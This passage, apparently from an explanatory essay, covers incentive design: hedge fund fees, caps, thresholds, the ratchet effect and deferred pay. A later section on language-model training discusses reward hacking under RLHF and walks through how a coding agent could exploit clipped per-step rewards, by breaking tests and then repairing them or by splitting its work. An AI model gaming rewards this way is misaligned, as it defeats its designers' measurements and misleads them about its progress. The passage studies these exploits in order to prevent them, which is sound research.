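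One reason is that investors cannot use one fund's losses to reduce the fee on another fund's gains. If an investor gains $30 in one fund and loses $20 in another, a 20% fee on the gain costs $6, or 60% of the combined profit of $10.

The other reason is that people abandon losing funds. Suppose a fund gains $20 in its first year and loses $20 in its second. The investor has paid a $4 fee on a profit that no longer exists. Under a high-water mark, the next $20 of gains will carry no performance fee, so the investor in effect holds a $4 credit. That credit disappears if the investor withdraws the money or the manager closes the fund.

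Ben-David and colleagues start from profits that investors kept and add these effects one at a time.

| Step | Performance fees | Combined profit | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits that funds did not later lose | $78.6bn | $410.9bn | 19.1% |
| Subtract losses that funds never recovered | $78.6bn | $228.2bn | 34.5% |
| Add fees on profits lost before investors withdrew | $97.9bn | $228.2bn | 42.9% |
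| Add fees on profits lost before funds closed | $110.1bn | $228.2bn | 48.3% |
| Add fees on lost profits in funds still open | $113.3bn | $228.2bn | 49.6% |

In this order, unrecovered losses add 15.3 percentage points to the rate, while withdrawals and closures together add 13.8. The split depends on the order because the same fees are a larger percentage of a smaller profit. If the fees on lost profits come first, withdrawals and closures add only 7.7 points and unrecovered losses add 22. The lack of netting across funds therefore seems to be the larger cause, though the two overlap because withdrawals and closures left many losses unrecovered.

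Funds at least 10% below their high-water marks closed at a rate of 7% to 9% per quarter, compared with 3% or less for funds above their marks. Investors also withdrew a net of about 4% of the money in these funds each quarter. Managers have good reason to close them, because a fund 25% below its mark has to gain 33% before it earns another performance fee, while a new fund can earn one from its first dollar of profit.

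Withdrawals and closures wiped out credits worth $49.9 billion, equal to 44% of all the performance fees that investors paid. Investors would not have kept all of these credits by staying, since many of the funds might never have recovered. But those who left didn't gain much, because funds performed slightly better after net withdrawals than after net deposits. Even the 2,767 funds that made no profit over their lifetimes collected performance fees averaging 0.79% of their assets per year.

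Private equity funds, which buy companies, property and other assets and usually hold them for years, also tend to charge 20% of profit. In a sample of 2,957 of them, Ben-David and colleagues estimate an effective rate of 21.8%. These funds traditionally have to return performance fees if later losses wipe out the profits. That requirement explains only part of the difference in effective rates between private equity and hedge funds, because private equity funds also lost less money. Their unrecovered losses cancelled about 8% of the other profits, compared with 44% in hedge funds. The estimate for private equity may also be somewhat low, because the data measure each fund by its overall result and could miss fees that a manager collected early and never returned.

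The 49.6% figure is an estimate because funds report returns after fees, so researchers have to infer the fees. It also depends heavily on the period. By the end of 2008, the industry had collected $51.9 billion in performance fees while making a combined loss of $1.3 billion, so an effective rate would have been meaningless. Ben-David and colleagues published the study in *The Review of Corporate Finance Studies* in 2026.

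The research firm LCH made a similar estimate, that hedge funds had kept half their gains as fees. Brown (2025) objects to it in *Did Hedge Funds Steal Half Their Investors' Money?*. He considers the outraged press coverage innumerate and points out that it is hard to say which funds count as hedge funds. This difficulty affects totals for the whole industry since 1949 more than a ratio calculated from a defined sample.

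Investors may not have overpaid by the full $70 billion difference, because managers who had to share losses might have demanded more than 19% of gains. Ben-David and colleagues suspect that investors did not foresee the cost, partly because industry estimates usually apply the contractual rate to the average return and so don't account for the losing funds. This is a plausible conjecture, but they have no survey of what investors expected in the 1990s.

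### Funds below their high-water marks

*High Water Marks* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross, 1998) calculates what a hedge fund contract costs an investor at the outset. It treats the manager's future fees as an option on a fund whose value moves randomly. Whenever the fund rises slightly above its previous peak, the high-water mark, the manager takes a share of the increase. The mark then moves up, which makes the next performance fee harder to earn, and the formula subtracts the resulting loss in future fees from the value of the payment.

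Under reasonable assumptions, a fund's fees and other costs are worth as much as 33% of the money invested, though 10% to 20% is more typical. Performance fees make up more of the total, and the annual management fee less, when the fund is volatile and investors are likely to leave. A manager could justify these costs by beating the market by as little as 3% a year, after adjusting for risk.

Their model takes the fund's volatility as given, but a manager can change it. Consider a fund worth 80 with a mark of 100. A bet of plus or minus 10 can't earn the manager a performance fee, because even a win leaves the fund below its mark. A bet of plus or minus 40 has an even chance of taking the fund to 120, which would earn a fee of 4. After a loss, a high-water mark therefore rewards only gambles large enough to take the fund above the mark.

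Braun and Roche found some evidence of this in hedge fund returns from 1976 to 2013. Being 20% below the high-water mark was associated with a standard deviation of returns 1.92 percentage points higher over the next 12 months, an increase of about 16%. Risk rose less steeply in funds that were likely to close, as expected if managers fear losing the fund. But turbulent markets can both push funds below their high-water marks and keep returns volatile afterwards, so some of the association may not be due to fees.

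Earlier studies disagree. According to Braun and Roche's review, Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001) found no excessive risk-taking below the high-water mark and thought managers were mainly worried about their reputations. Aragon and Nanda (2012) found that poor performers tended to increase risk, but not if they had a high-water mark. Buraschi and colleagues found that funds far below their marks reduced risk. Managers may gamble when they have little left to protect, which depends on their other fees, their reputations and how easily they could start again. The evidence does not support a general rule that they gamble after losses.

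### Which remedies help?

The most direct remedy is to make the agent share losses at the same rate as gains. In the opening example, a manager who paid 20% of losses would make nothing on average from the bet and 0.2 from the safe investment. *Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2021) shows that fees which reward and penalise results symmetrically around a suitable benchmark can bring a manager's risk-taking close to what investors want. The paper assumes that the manager has useful private information, so this result concerns how a skilled manager invests. It does not overturn Foster and Young's result about telling skilled managers from unskilled ones.

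An agent with limited wealth can still share losses if it receives a fixed fee large enough to cover the deductions. With a fixed fee of 2, the manager would earn 2.2 from the safe investment and either 4 or nothing from the bet, for an average of 2. Investors could also cut both the manager's share and the fixed fee to a quarter, but then the safe gain of 1 would add only 0.05 to the manager's pay. Ector County's tutoring contract similarly deducts for lost ground from a payment for each session.

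Co-investment requires the manager to put personal money into the fund. In the opening example, the manager would have to own more than 44% of the fund before the safe investment paid better than the bet, though a cautious manager could own less. Co-investment doesn't deter a risk-neutral imitator, because his own money would earn no more than the benchmark on average if he invested it honestly, and it earns the same in the imitation fund. A manager may also be able to cancel the risk with private trades.

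Netting gains and losses across a company's funds, as Ben-David and colleagues recommend, makes it much less profitable for an imitator to spread his risk. Suppose he splits $100 million among 20 funds and imitates ten years of 10% excess returns with independent bets. Leaving aside management fees and the growth of the benchmark, a 20% bonus at the end would average $12.3 million in total if each fund counted separately. If the company first had to subtract the collapsed funds' losses, the average would fall to $2.3 million. He could restore it to $12.3 million by making the same bet in every fund, but he would then have a 61% chance of earning no bonus.

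Netting also has drawbacks for honest companies. A team that does well may go unpaid because of another team's losses, and its members may then leave for a company without that problem. Investors who spread their money across different companies would still pay each winner in full.

A loss reserve holds back part of each bonus and returns it to investors if later losses cancel the profit. Private equity contracts use escrow accounts and clawbacks for this purpose. Sussman and Viski-Hanka (2014), in *Private Equity Funds Clawbacks and Investor Givebacks*, describe a tension between motivating the manager and protecting investors from overpaying. Ben-David and colleagues suggest letting hedge fund investors claw back fees for about seven years, long enough to include both good and bad markets. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds, reports that investors increasingly obtain clawbacks of some past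 fees.

The hedge fund figures give a rough idea of how much a reserve could help. If investors had recovered every fee on profits that funds later lost, and nobody had behaved differently, the effective rate would have fallen from 49.6% to 34.5%. Lowering it further to 19% would have required netting gains against losses across all the funds. A reserve contains only past bonuses, so it is empty when a fund loses money from the start.

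Disclosing positions weakens the imitator's main advantage, which is that investors can't see the risk he is taking. His record looks excellent until the fund collapses, but a list of his trades would show that he had sold options that could wipe it out. Foster and Young think an auditor might recognise the simple version of the trade, although a manager could disguise it. They conclude in their 2010 paper that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not remove the opportunity for gaming unless managers' positions and strategies are also transparent.

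A skilled manager may reasonably refuse to publish trades that competitors could copy, so an independent auditor might have to inspect the trades in confidence. The inspection should also cover the manager's personal account. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* finds that restrictions on trading are essential to a good contract, because a manager who can trade freely can undo the incentives in the fee. For example, a manager with money in the fund could privately buy options that pay out if the fund collapses.

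## What do caps and target thresholds do to behaviour?

A threshold or cap makes the reward for an extra unit of work higher in some situations than in others. Agents respond by working hardest where that reward is highest and by moving results from one period to another.

### How the incentive depends on distance from the target

Suppose an agent receives a bonus B if the measure reaches a target T. The measure equals the result the agent expects, e, plus noise. The agent therefore gets the bonus if the noise is at least T − e. If F(x) is the probability that the noise is below x, the average bonus is

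B × [1 − F(T − e)].

Raising e by one unit adds about

B × f(T − e),

where f is the density of the noise, or how likely the noise is to fall close to a given value. Normal noise has a bell-shaped density that is highest at zero. Extra work therefore pays best when the agent expects to land right on the target, and almost nothing when the agent is far above or below it.

Under a cap, the agent earns b per unit of the measure, up to C. Another unit of work increases the reward only if the measure ends up below the cap, so it adds b × F(C − e) on average.

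The table compares three ways of paying a tutoring firm for one pupil, whose measured gain has an error of 8.5 points. For each, it shows how much raising the pupil's expected gain by one point is worth to the firm.

| Expected gain | Linear: $10 per point | Threshold: $200 from 15 points up | Cap: $10 per point, up to 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | $10 | $1.27 | $9.77 |
| 6.5 | $10 | $5.69 | $8.41 |
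| 15 | $10 | $9.39 | $5.00 |
| 23.5 | $10 | $5.69 | $1.59 |
| 32 | $10 | $1.27 | $0.23 |

With the threshold, a firm earns seven times as much for raising a pupil's score by one point if the pupil is near the target than if the pupil is 17 points away, so it has little reason to help its weakest or strongest pupils. With the cap, only the strongest pupils lose out.

A more precise test makes this problem worse. If the error halves, a point is worth $18.77 to the firm for a pupil expected to land on the target, but less than a cent for one 17 points away. The same happens as a deadline approaches. If a salesperson's yearly total depends on twelve months of independent luck, the luck remaining in December has a standard deviation only 1/√12 as large as the whole year's. The bell curve is then 3.5 times as high and as narrow as in January, so in December the bonus strongly motivates people who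 are close to the target and hardly anyone else.

Thresholds also give agents a reason to prefer erratic results when they expect to miss the target and steady results when they expect to beat it. If a pupil's expected gain is 5 points short of the target, the firm has a 28% chance of the bonus, and doubling the error raises this to 38%. If the expected gain is 5 points above the target, doubling the error lowers the chance from 72% to 62%.

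### Moving results into another period

A salesperson earns 10% of the first $100,000 of sales each quarter. Customers are ready to order $130,000 this quarter and $80,000 next quarter, which would earn the salesperson $10,000 and $8,000. If a customer agrees to delay a $20,000 order by a few weeks, until next quarter, the salesperson earns $10,000 in both quarters. The company pays $2,000 more for the same sales and risks losing the order while the customer waits.

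A target encourages some people to delay sales and others to hurry them. Someone with $95,000 of orders and a bonus at $100,000 will try to bring an order forward, perhaps by offering a discount. Someone with $40,000 has little hope of the bonus and does better to save orders for next quarter. Under a linear rule with a constant rate, moving an order changes only the date of payment.

Executives can also move profits between years through accounting. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and its cash flow from operations, and managers control part of this difference. For example, they can speed up deliveries at the end of the year or choose how to value unsold goods. *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) tested whether managers used this freedom to increase their bonuses.

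Bonus plans of the time typically set aside a percentage of profit above a minimum. In 1980, Standard Oil of California's plan allowed bonuses of up to 2% of the amount by which income exceeded 6% of the company's capital. Some plans also had a cap, such as Gulf Oil's, which limited the bonus fund to 10% of the dividends paid to shareholders. Healy predicted that managers would shift profit into the current year when doing so would increase their bonus, and out of the current year when profit was already above the cap or too far below the minimum to reach it. Accountants say managers are "taking a bath" when they make a bad year's profit look worse so that the next year's looks better.

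Healy collected the bonus plans of 94 large US industrial companies, covering 1,527 company-years, 447 of them under a cap. In plans with a cap, accruals were significantly more likely to be negative when profit was too low for a bonus or cash flow was above the cap. In plans without a cap, there was mixed evidence that managers lowered reported profit further when it was already too low for a bonus. Accruals were negative in 62% of the years when profit fell below the minimum and 64% of the other years, but they averaged −3.7% of assets in the low-profit years and −1.6% in the others.

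Healy acknowledges that this test is flawed. Accruals equal profit minus cash flow, so companies with unusually high cash flow tend to have low accruals even if nobody is manipulating anything. A second test therefore compared companies with similar cash flows. Companies above their cap had lower average accruals than companies without a cap in nine out of ten groups. Companies below their cap had higher accruals than those without one, also in nine out of ten groups, as expected if managers were moving profit from one year to another. The second test is much more convincing, though companies that adopt caps may differ in other ways. Healy found no such pattern in formal changes of accounting method, which are harder to reverse the next year.

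According to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, Holthausen and colleagues (1995) could not replicate all of Healy's findings, and Gaver and colleagues (1995) found that managers smoothed profits instead of taking a bath. This makes the bath the more doubtful of Healy's predictions.

### Evidence from sales

Pay plans can also affect real sales. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, used US data from 1985 to 1992. Because companies end their financial years in different months, Oyer could separate the effect of a company's year-end from that of Christmas or summer. Manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Prices also varied over the financial year.

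The rise and fall were roughly similar in size, which suggests that salespeople were bringing orders forward. But Oyer did not observe the pay contracts, and companies often choose a financial year to suit the seasons of their business. Company totals can also hide some of the gaming. If one salesperson hurries a $50,000 order to reach a target while a colleague who has already reached it delays one of the same size, the total does not change.

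*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied individual deals at a large software company. The commission rate rose with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter, so salespeople earned more by closing several deals in the same quarter. Suppose the rate is 2% on the first $1 million and 10% above that. Two $1 million deals earn the salesperson $40,000 if they close in separate quarters and $120,000 if they close in the same one. If one customer will sign early only for a 20% discount, the salesperson still earns $100,000, but the company loses $200,000 of revenue. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to lower prices when they had a financial reason to close a deal that quarter, and estimated that this cost the company 6% to 8% of revenue.

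In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair (2011) studied salespeople at a US contact lens manufacturer who earned commission only on sales between a quota and a ceiling. The salespeople appeared to work less hard early in each quarter than towards the end. Misra and Nair estimated how they would respond to other plans and recommended removing both the quota and the ceiling. The company did so, and its revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. This is a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the increase. The company also removed the quota and the ceiling at the same time, so the overall result does not show how much each change contributed.

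### Should pay be a straight line?

Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that companies should remove every jump and kink from their pay plans. He says that managers conceal what they know while negotiating a target, so the company plans with bad information, and then distort their results to hit the target. If each unit of profit adds the same amount to a manager's pay, regardless of the budget, managers gain nothing by doing either.

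The argument for linear contracts is strong when agents can easily move results between periods, but these contracts still reward other kinds of gaming, such as drilling for the test. Agents with limited wealth will usually also need a floor on their pay.

Bonham (2019), in *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation*, notes that executives' bonuses often still have both a minimum threshold and a cap, despite decades of research on the harm they do, and looks to accounting for an explanation. Employers also have simpler reasons for a cap. An oil company's profits may double because the price of oil did, and its shareholders may not want to pay executives for that. Comparing the company with its rivals would remove this luck more precisely, but a cap is easier to write into a contract. A school district with a fixed budget also has to know the most it could owe in bonuses.

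Measurement error can also justify a cap when very high scores are usually mistakes. Suppose correctly recorded gains follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 9, but 1% of records contain a clerical error that makes any gain from −50 to 50 equally likely. A recorded gain of 20 is then almost certainly correct, but a recorded gain of 40 has a 74% chance of being an error, so doubling the reward between 20 and 40 would mostly reward clerical errors.

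Finally, a cap makes gambling less attractive to an agent who doesn't share losses. The hedge fund manager who took 20% of profits earned more on average from an even bet of $10 million than from a certain gain of $1 million. If the manager's pay were capped at $400,000, the bet would pay the manager $200,000 on average, the same as the certain gain. But the manager would also have no reason to earn an honest profit above $2 million.

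A designer who needs to limit each payment can carry the excess forward. In the sales example, the $30,000 above the cap would count towards the next quarter, so the salesperson would have no reason to delay an order. This works only if the salesperson expects to stay and to have a quarter below the cap fairly soon.

### When good results raise the next target

Companies often base next year's target on this year's result. Agents who expect this hold back, because a good year makes the following years harder. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

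Suppose an agent earns b for each unit above the target, and each year the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the latest result. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by λ, the target after that by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the agent values money received a year later at δ times its present value, and expects to stay in the job indefinitely, the extra unit is worth only

b × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − λ)).

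With b = $10 and δ = 0.9, this is $3.08 if next year's target moves a quarter of the way to this year's result, $1.82 if it moves halfway, and $1 if it moves all the way. An agent who plans to leave at the end of the year still gets the full $10.

Setting each year's target at the previous year's result rewards only changes, as full netting does. Netting works for a pupil's test score because a pupil who has learned fractions usually still knows them the following month, without being taught again. But sales start from zero every year, so a salesperson who raises them from $1 million to $1.1 million and keeps them there has to do the extra work every year but is paid for it once. The company could avoid this by fixing the target for several years, or by basing it on what similar salespeople achieve.

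Training methods such as GRPO also compare each result with an average, but they don't create the same ratchet, because the policy gets no credit for doing badly now to lower a later average.

### Bounded rewards for language models

A cap has different effects in training, because a language model that writes one answer and receives one score cannot save results for a later period. Overoptimisation also makes the highest scores the least trustworthy.

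Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend that rewards have a fixed upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score r of the model's answer with the score r₀ of an answer by the model as it was before this training, and pays

1/(1 + e^−(r − r₀)).

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. If the two score equally, the reward is 0.5. A 2-point lead raises it to 0.88, but widening the lead from 4 points to 6 adds less than 0.02. By default the method averages over ten reference answers, though one is enough for good results.

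Fu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train a small language model, Gemma2-2B, with several versions of the reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. The win rates below compare each trained model with the model before PPO, corrected for answer length. The last column shows results from a separate test of conversation.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Conversation score |
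|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

In a separate comparison, a fixed ceiling on the raw score also reduced hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it more. The clipped reward in the table probably failed because its ceiling rose as training raised the average score, so the policy could keep increasing its reward by exploiting the same errors.

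Some of the damage may have come from unstable training rather than reward hacking. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make that network unstable. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that stability explains an important part of the benefit. On another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, training with raw scores did not collapse. PAR also did little to improve the best version of a model found during training. Its main advantage was that the model stayed good for longer, so the designer could be less precise about when to stop training.

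A hard cap has its own drawback, because every answer above it gets the same reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first chooses a reward and the model then maximises that reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. This penalty can make even an accurate reward too weak. In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2. Using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%, while using 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

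Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum, the best reward function gives the maximum to every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold differs for each question, and equals the average value of the answers the model gives after responding to the reward. In the example, with a maximum of 3, the threshold is 1.69. This lies between the values of the two answers, so the better one earns 3 and the other earns 0.

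This is consistent with the case against thresholds for people. A salesperson far below a quota gives up, but this threshold is always set at what the model can achieve on average for that question. The proof also assumes that the user's valuation of each answer is known. In practice, Wang and colleagues found a sharp threshold too sensitive to small differences, so they replaced it with a smooth curve.

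They also tested a plain cap while steering the model Qwen3-8B as it wrote, without retraining it. They report that capping reduced reward hacking but made the model treat excellent answers as no better than acceptable ones. With one steering method, the cap removed nearly all of the uncapped reward's improvement. The average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the uncapped reward, 2.96 with the cap and 3.37 with their smooth threshold. With another method, the cap scored slightly higher than the uncapped reward (3.29 and 3.26), and the smooth threshold again scored highest, at 3.40. These averages come from the same reward model that did the steering, so they are poor evidence about hacking, although GPT-4 also preferred the smooth threshold's answers to those from the uncapped reward.

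### Clipping the reward for each step

When a task has many steps, a cap on each step works much like a cap on each quarter. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains programming agents by rewarding progress as they work. Each time the agent changes the code, the system repeats the change in a separate copy and runs the tests there. The number of tests that pass is the potential function, and the reward depends on the change in that number.

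When the task is to write a whole program, a single change can affect hundreds of tests. Cui and colleagues therefore limit the counted change in passing tests at each step to between −6 and +3, and multiply it by 0.1. The lower limit is further from zero so that breaking tests can lower the reward more than fixing them can raise it. They argue that rewarding changes in the potential discourages an agent from breaking working code in order to repair it.

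With clipping, gains and losses no longer always cancel. Suppose the agent breaks 12 tests in one step, and clipping limits the penalty to 6. It then repairs three tests in each of the next four steps and receives 3 each time, or 12 in total. The program is back where it started, but the agent has a net reward of 6, or 0.6 after multiplying by 0.1. Cui and colleagues do not give this example, and they report no agent behaving this way in their main results.

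Their training method also makes the trick hard to learn. It gives each step its own reward plus 20% of later rewards, a share that shrinks by a tenth with every step. The step that breaks the tests gets −0.6 for its own effect and about +0.19 from the four repairs, a total of −0.41. Even an endless series of repairs would add only 0.54, so training would always discourage the breaking step, even though the loop as a whole earns a positive reward. The system also sometimes combines consecutive changes to the same files and counts only their net effect, which would remove the gain from a loop inside that group.

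The agent would more easily learn to split up its work. A change that makes 12 new tests pass earns 0.3, while four changes that each add 3 tests earn 1.2 in total. The first of the four gets 0.45 once its share of the later rewards is included, so here both the credit for individual steps and the total reward favour splitting. An agent that could finish a feature in one step would have a reason to hold some of it back, like the salesperson who saves orders for the next quarter.

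The reported results show no sign of this. On NL2Repo-Bench, which tests agents on building programs from written descriptions, the agent trained this way scored 33.1 and took an average of 90 turns, while the agent trained with plain GRPO scored 28.0 and took 124. But Cui and colleagues report the best version from each training run, which could hide an exploit that appeared later. They tested individual components on bug fixing, where they don't clip the reward, so it is also unclear how much the clip helps.

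A designer can limit large rewards and still have losses and recoveries cancel by transforming the number of passing tests before taking differences. With the square root, for example, going from 0 to 100 passing tests earns 10 instead of 100. Falling from 100 to 88 reduces the reward by about 0.62, and climbing back to 100 restores the same amount, whether the agent repairs the tests all at once or one at a time.

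## How long should payment wait for a late outcome?

When a loan officer approves a loan, the bank knows almost nothing about how carefully the officer checked the borrower, but after three years of repayments it knows much more. If the bank waits until then to pay the officer's bonus, the officer will want a larger one, because most people would rather have their money now. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) work out how a principal (here, the bank) should balance better evidence against the impatience of the agent (the officer). In their model, the agent acts once, at the start, and the evidence arrives afterwards.

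### What the record reveals

The theory measures evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a record would be if the agent had been careful with how probable it would be if the agent had not. A working-paper version, Inderst and Opp (2019), *Only Time Will Tell*, puts this on a convenient scale:

L = 1 − (probability of the record if careless)/(probability of the record if careful).

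A negative L suggests the agent was careless, an L of zero gives no evidence either way, and an L of 1 means a careless agent could not have produced the record.

Suppose a carefully checked loan defaults at a rate of 0.1 a year and a carelessly checked one at 0.6. The chance of surviving the first year is then 90% for the careful loan and 55% for the careless one, so a loan that survives the year gets L = 0.39. L is 0.78 for a loan that survives three years and −3.7 for one that defaults within the first year.

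If the officer is indifferent to risk and the bank cannot impose fines, the best contract pays only for the record with the highest L at the payment date. Suppose a bonus for a particular record pays a careful officer $1 on average. It pays a careless officer 1 − L dollars on average, so the officer gains an average of L dollars by being careful. Spending the same amount on a record with a lower L gives the officer less incentive to be careful.

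The record with the highest L may not look like success. Inderst and Opp give an example in which the principal wants work whose benefits come later. A short-term approach succeeds half the time in every period, while the desired one succeeds a third of the time in the first period and five ninths of the time in the second. After two periods, a failure followed by a success gives L = 0.33, the highest possible value. Two successes give L = −0.35 because the short-term approach is more likely than the desired one to produce them.

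### The best date

As time passes, the highest possible L can only rise or stay the same, since the principal is free to ignore later evidence. In the loan example the best record is always survival, and after t years

L = 1 − exp(−kt),

where k is the gap between the two default rates, here 0.5. Let d be the agent's extra impatience, meaning the amount by which the agent's yearly discount rate exceeds the principal's. The best date is the one that maximises

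exp(−dt) × [1 − exp(−kt)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives k exp(−kt) = d[1 − exp(−kt)], and solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + k/d)/k.

With k = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this is about 3.6 years.

The table assumes that careful checking costs the officer $10,000 in effort, that careless checking costs nothing, and that the officer has no other job offer. The bonus must then be worth $10,000/L to the officer. For simplicity, the table also assumes that the bank's discount rate is zero.

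| Years until payment | L if the loan survives | Value of bonus to officer | Average cost to bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | $25,400 | $28,100 |
| 2 | 0.63 | $15,800 | $19,300 |
| 3.6 | 0.83 | $12,000 | $17,200 |
| 5 | 0.92 | $10,900 | $18,000 |
| 10 | 0.99 | $10,100 | $27,400 |

If the bank pays early, the bonus has to be large because a careless officer also has a good chance of collecting it. Waiting too long is also expensive, because the officer values distant money so little. Paying at any time between three and five years costs the bank at most 5% more than the minimum, so a designer with only rough estimates of k and d can still choose a reasonable date.

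If the evidence arrives more slowly, the bank should wait longer, but always less than 1/d, which is ten years here. With k = 0.1, the best wait is 6.9 years. A learned policy doesn't have to be given more reward for waiting, so the main drawback of delay for its designer is longer training.

### Outside offers and a second payment date

The 3.6-year contract is worth $2,000 to the officer after the cost of effort. If another employer offers a job worth $5,000 after effort, the bank has to provide a package worth $15,000. A larger package gives the officer more to lose, so each dollar of it can depend on weaker evidence. An L of two thirds is enough, because $15,000 × 2/3 = $10,000, and survival reaches that level after 2.2 years. This contract costs the bank $18,700.

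The bank could instead keep the 3.6-year bonus and add $3,000 in cash at the start, but that would cost $20,200. Inderst and Opp show that such a combination is always worse when each further gain in L requires a bigger increase in waiting costs than the one before, as it does here.

A second payment date helps when evidence arrives in bursts. Suppose the bank learns only from a review after one year, where the best result gives L = 0.4, and an audit after five years, where the best result gives L = 0.9. Paying the entire $15,000 package after the audit would cost $24,700. If the bank instead pays a bonus worth $7,000 after the review and one worth $8,000 after the audit, the cost falls to $20,900. The bonuses give the officer $2,800 and $7,200 of incentive to be careful, which add up to the required $10,000. Inderst and Opp prove that a risk-neutral agent never needs more than two payment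 dates, and that one is enough when outside offers don't determine the size of the package.

All of this depends on the bank keeping its word. Once the officer has checked the loan, the 3.6-year bonus is worth $12,000 to the officer and costs the bank $17,200, so both would gain if the bank replaced it with $15,000 in cash immediately. An officer who expects such a settlement has no reason to be careful. An earlier paper titled *Only time will tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2017) therefore assumes that the principal can commit to the original schedule. The agent must also be unable to borrow against the bonus.

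Inderst and Opp find support in a 2014 study by Gopalan and colleagues, who measured how long American executives wait for their pay on average. The wait was longer in companies that spend heavily on research or have more room to grow, where the results of good decisions presumably take longer to appear. It was also longer where managers were more entrenched, which fits the prediction that agents who are harder to motivate should wait longer. The companies differ in many other ways, so these findings are consistent with the theory but don't test it closely.

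### Agents who dislike risk

A risk-averse officer would dislike one large bonus that disappears if a single loan defaults. Inderst and Opp find that the principal should then spread pay over more dates and reward a wider range of records, with more money for better ones. A loan that defaults after exactly five years, which has an L of about 0.5, might still earn the officer something, because most careless loans would have failed sooner.

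The standard also rises with time. If d is 0.1 and outside offers don't matter, the agent needs an L about 10.5% higher to earn the same amount a year later, because stronger evidence is needed to justify the extra wait. Pay becomes less sensitive to performance over time if, as economists usually assume, people mind a given gamble less when they are richer. Private equity contracts have a similar rising hurdle, because managers must earn investors a return that grows each year before taking a share of profit. The model assumes that the agent cannot save privately, which is less realistic for a banker than for a salesperson living from one commission to the next.

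### Clawback and deferral

An employer can defer payment until the evidence arrives, or pay at once with a clawback, which requires the employee to return the money if later evidence is bad. In theory, the two can create the same incentive. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) treats them as equivalent provided the employee cannot spend the money until the clawback period ends.

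If an employer pays a bonus before the outcome is known, the employee can spend it, and the employer risks not getting it back. Suppose the bank pays the loan officer's bonus immediately and tries to recover it after 3.6 years if the loan has defaulted. If the bank can always recover the money, a bonus of $24,600 gives the officer enough reason to be careful and costs the bank $17,200 on average, the same as deferring the bonus. If the bank recovers the money only half the time, the bonus has to double to $49,100, and the average cost rises to about $41,700.

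Deferral exposes the employee to a different risk, since they may lose the bonus if the employer goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons. That exposure may be desirable for a senior banker whose decisions could bankrupt the bank, but for a junior employee it mostly adds noise. An escrow account, where a third party holds the money, protects each side against the other's default, but the employee still has to wait.

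Deferral and clawback also differ in what each side has to prove. If a deferred bonus depends on a loan surviving, the employer can withhold payment when the loan defaults, and an employee who disagrees has to make a claim. With clawback, the employer has to show that the trigger occurred and then collect the money, perhaps from someone who has left the company, so a clear trigger matters more. The US clawback rule for executives applies when a company restates its accounts, which is easier to establish than poor judgment. But the rule would not cover a disastrous loan that the company recorded correctly.

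Neither arrangement does much against a fund manager who imitates skill with bets that rarely fail, as Foster and Young showed.

### When compulsory deferral backfires

After the 2007–08 financial crisis, regulators blamed short-term bonuses for encouraging bankers to take excessive risks. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that by 2021, UK rules required banks to defer variable pay for three to seven years and allowed them to claw it back for seven to ten years in cases of severe underperformance. The rules covered 1,746 employees at Barclays alone. UK regulators changed the deferral rules in 2025.

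The loan example shows why a longer wait may not make bankers more careful. Suppose a regulator requires a seven-year wait and the bank leaves the bonus at $24,600. The evidence improves, but the officer now values the money less and has a greater chance of losing it to an unlucky default. Being careful gains the officer only $5,900, which no longer covers the $10,000 cost of the effort.

Raising the bonus enough to make care worthwhile again would increase the bank's average cost from $17,200 to $20,800. If careful lending is worth $19,000 to the shareholders, they will pay for it only without the rule.

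Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, analyse this response in a model where a manager can choose any level of care. Shareholders want too little care because they expect the government to rescue the bank's creditors, which makes borrowing for risky projects cheap. A deferral rule works like a tax on the pay contracts shareholders offer the manager, without changing what shareholders want. It increases care only if it raises the cost of contracts that encourage low care by more than the cost of those that encourage high care.

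That happens reliably when the required wait is only moderately longer than the bank would have chosen and the manager has good outside offers. Those offers determine how much the manager's pay must be worth, so the bank can get more care only by tying pay to a longer record. Contracts that induce more care therefore already pay late, so a slightly longer minimum wait raises the cost only of contracts that induce less care.

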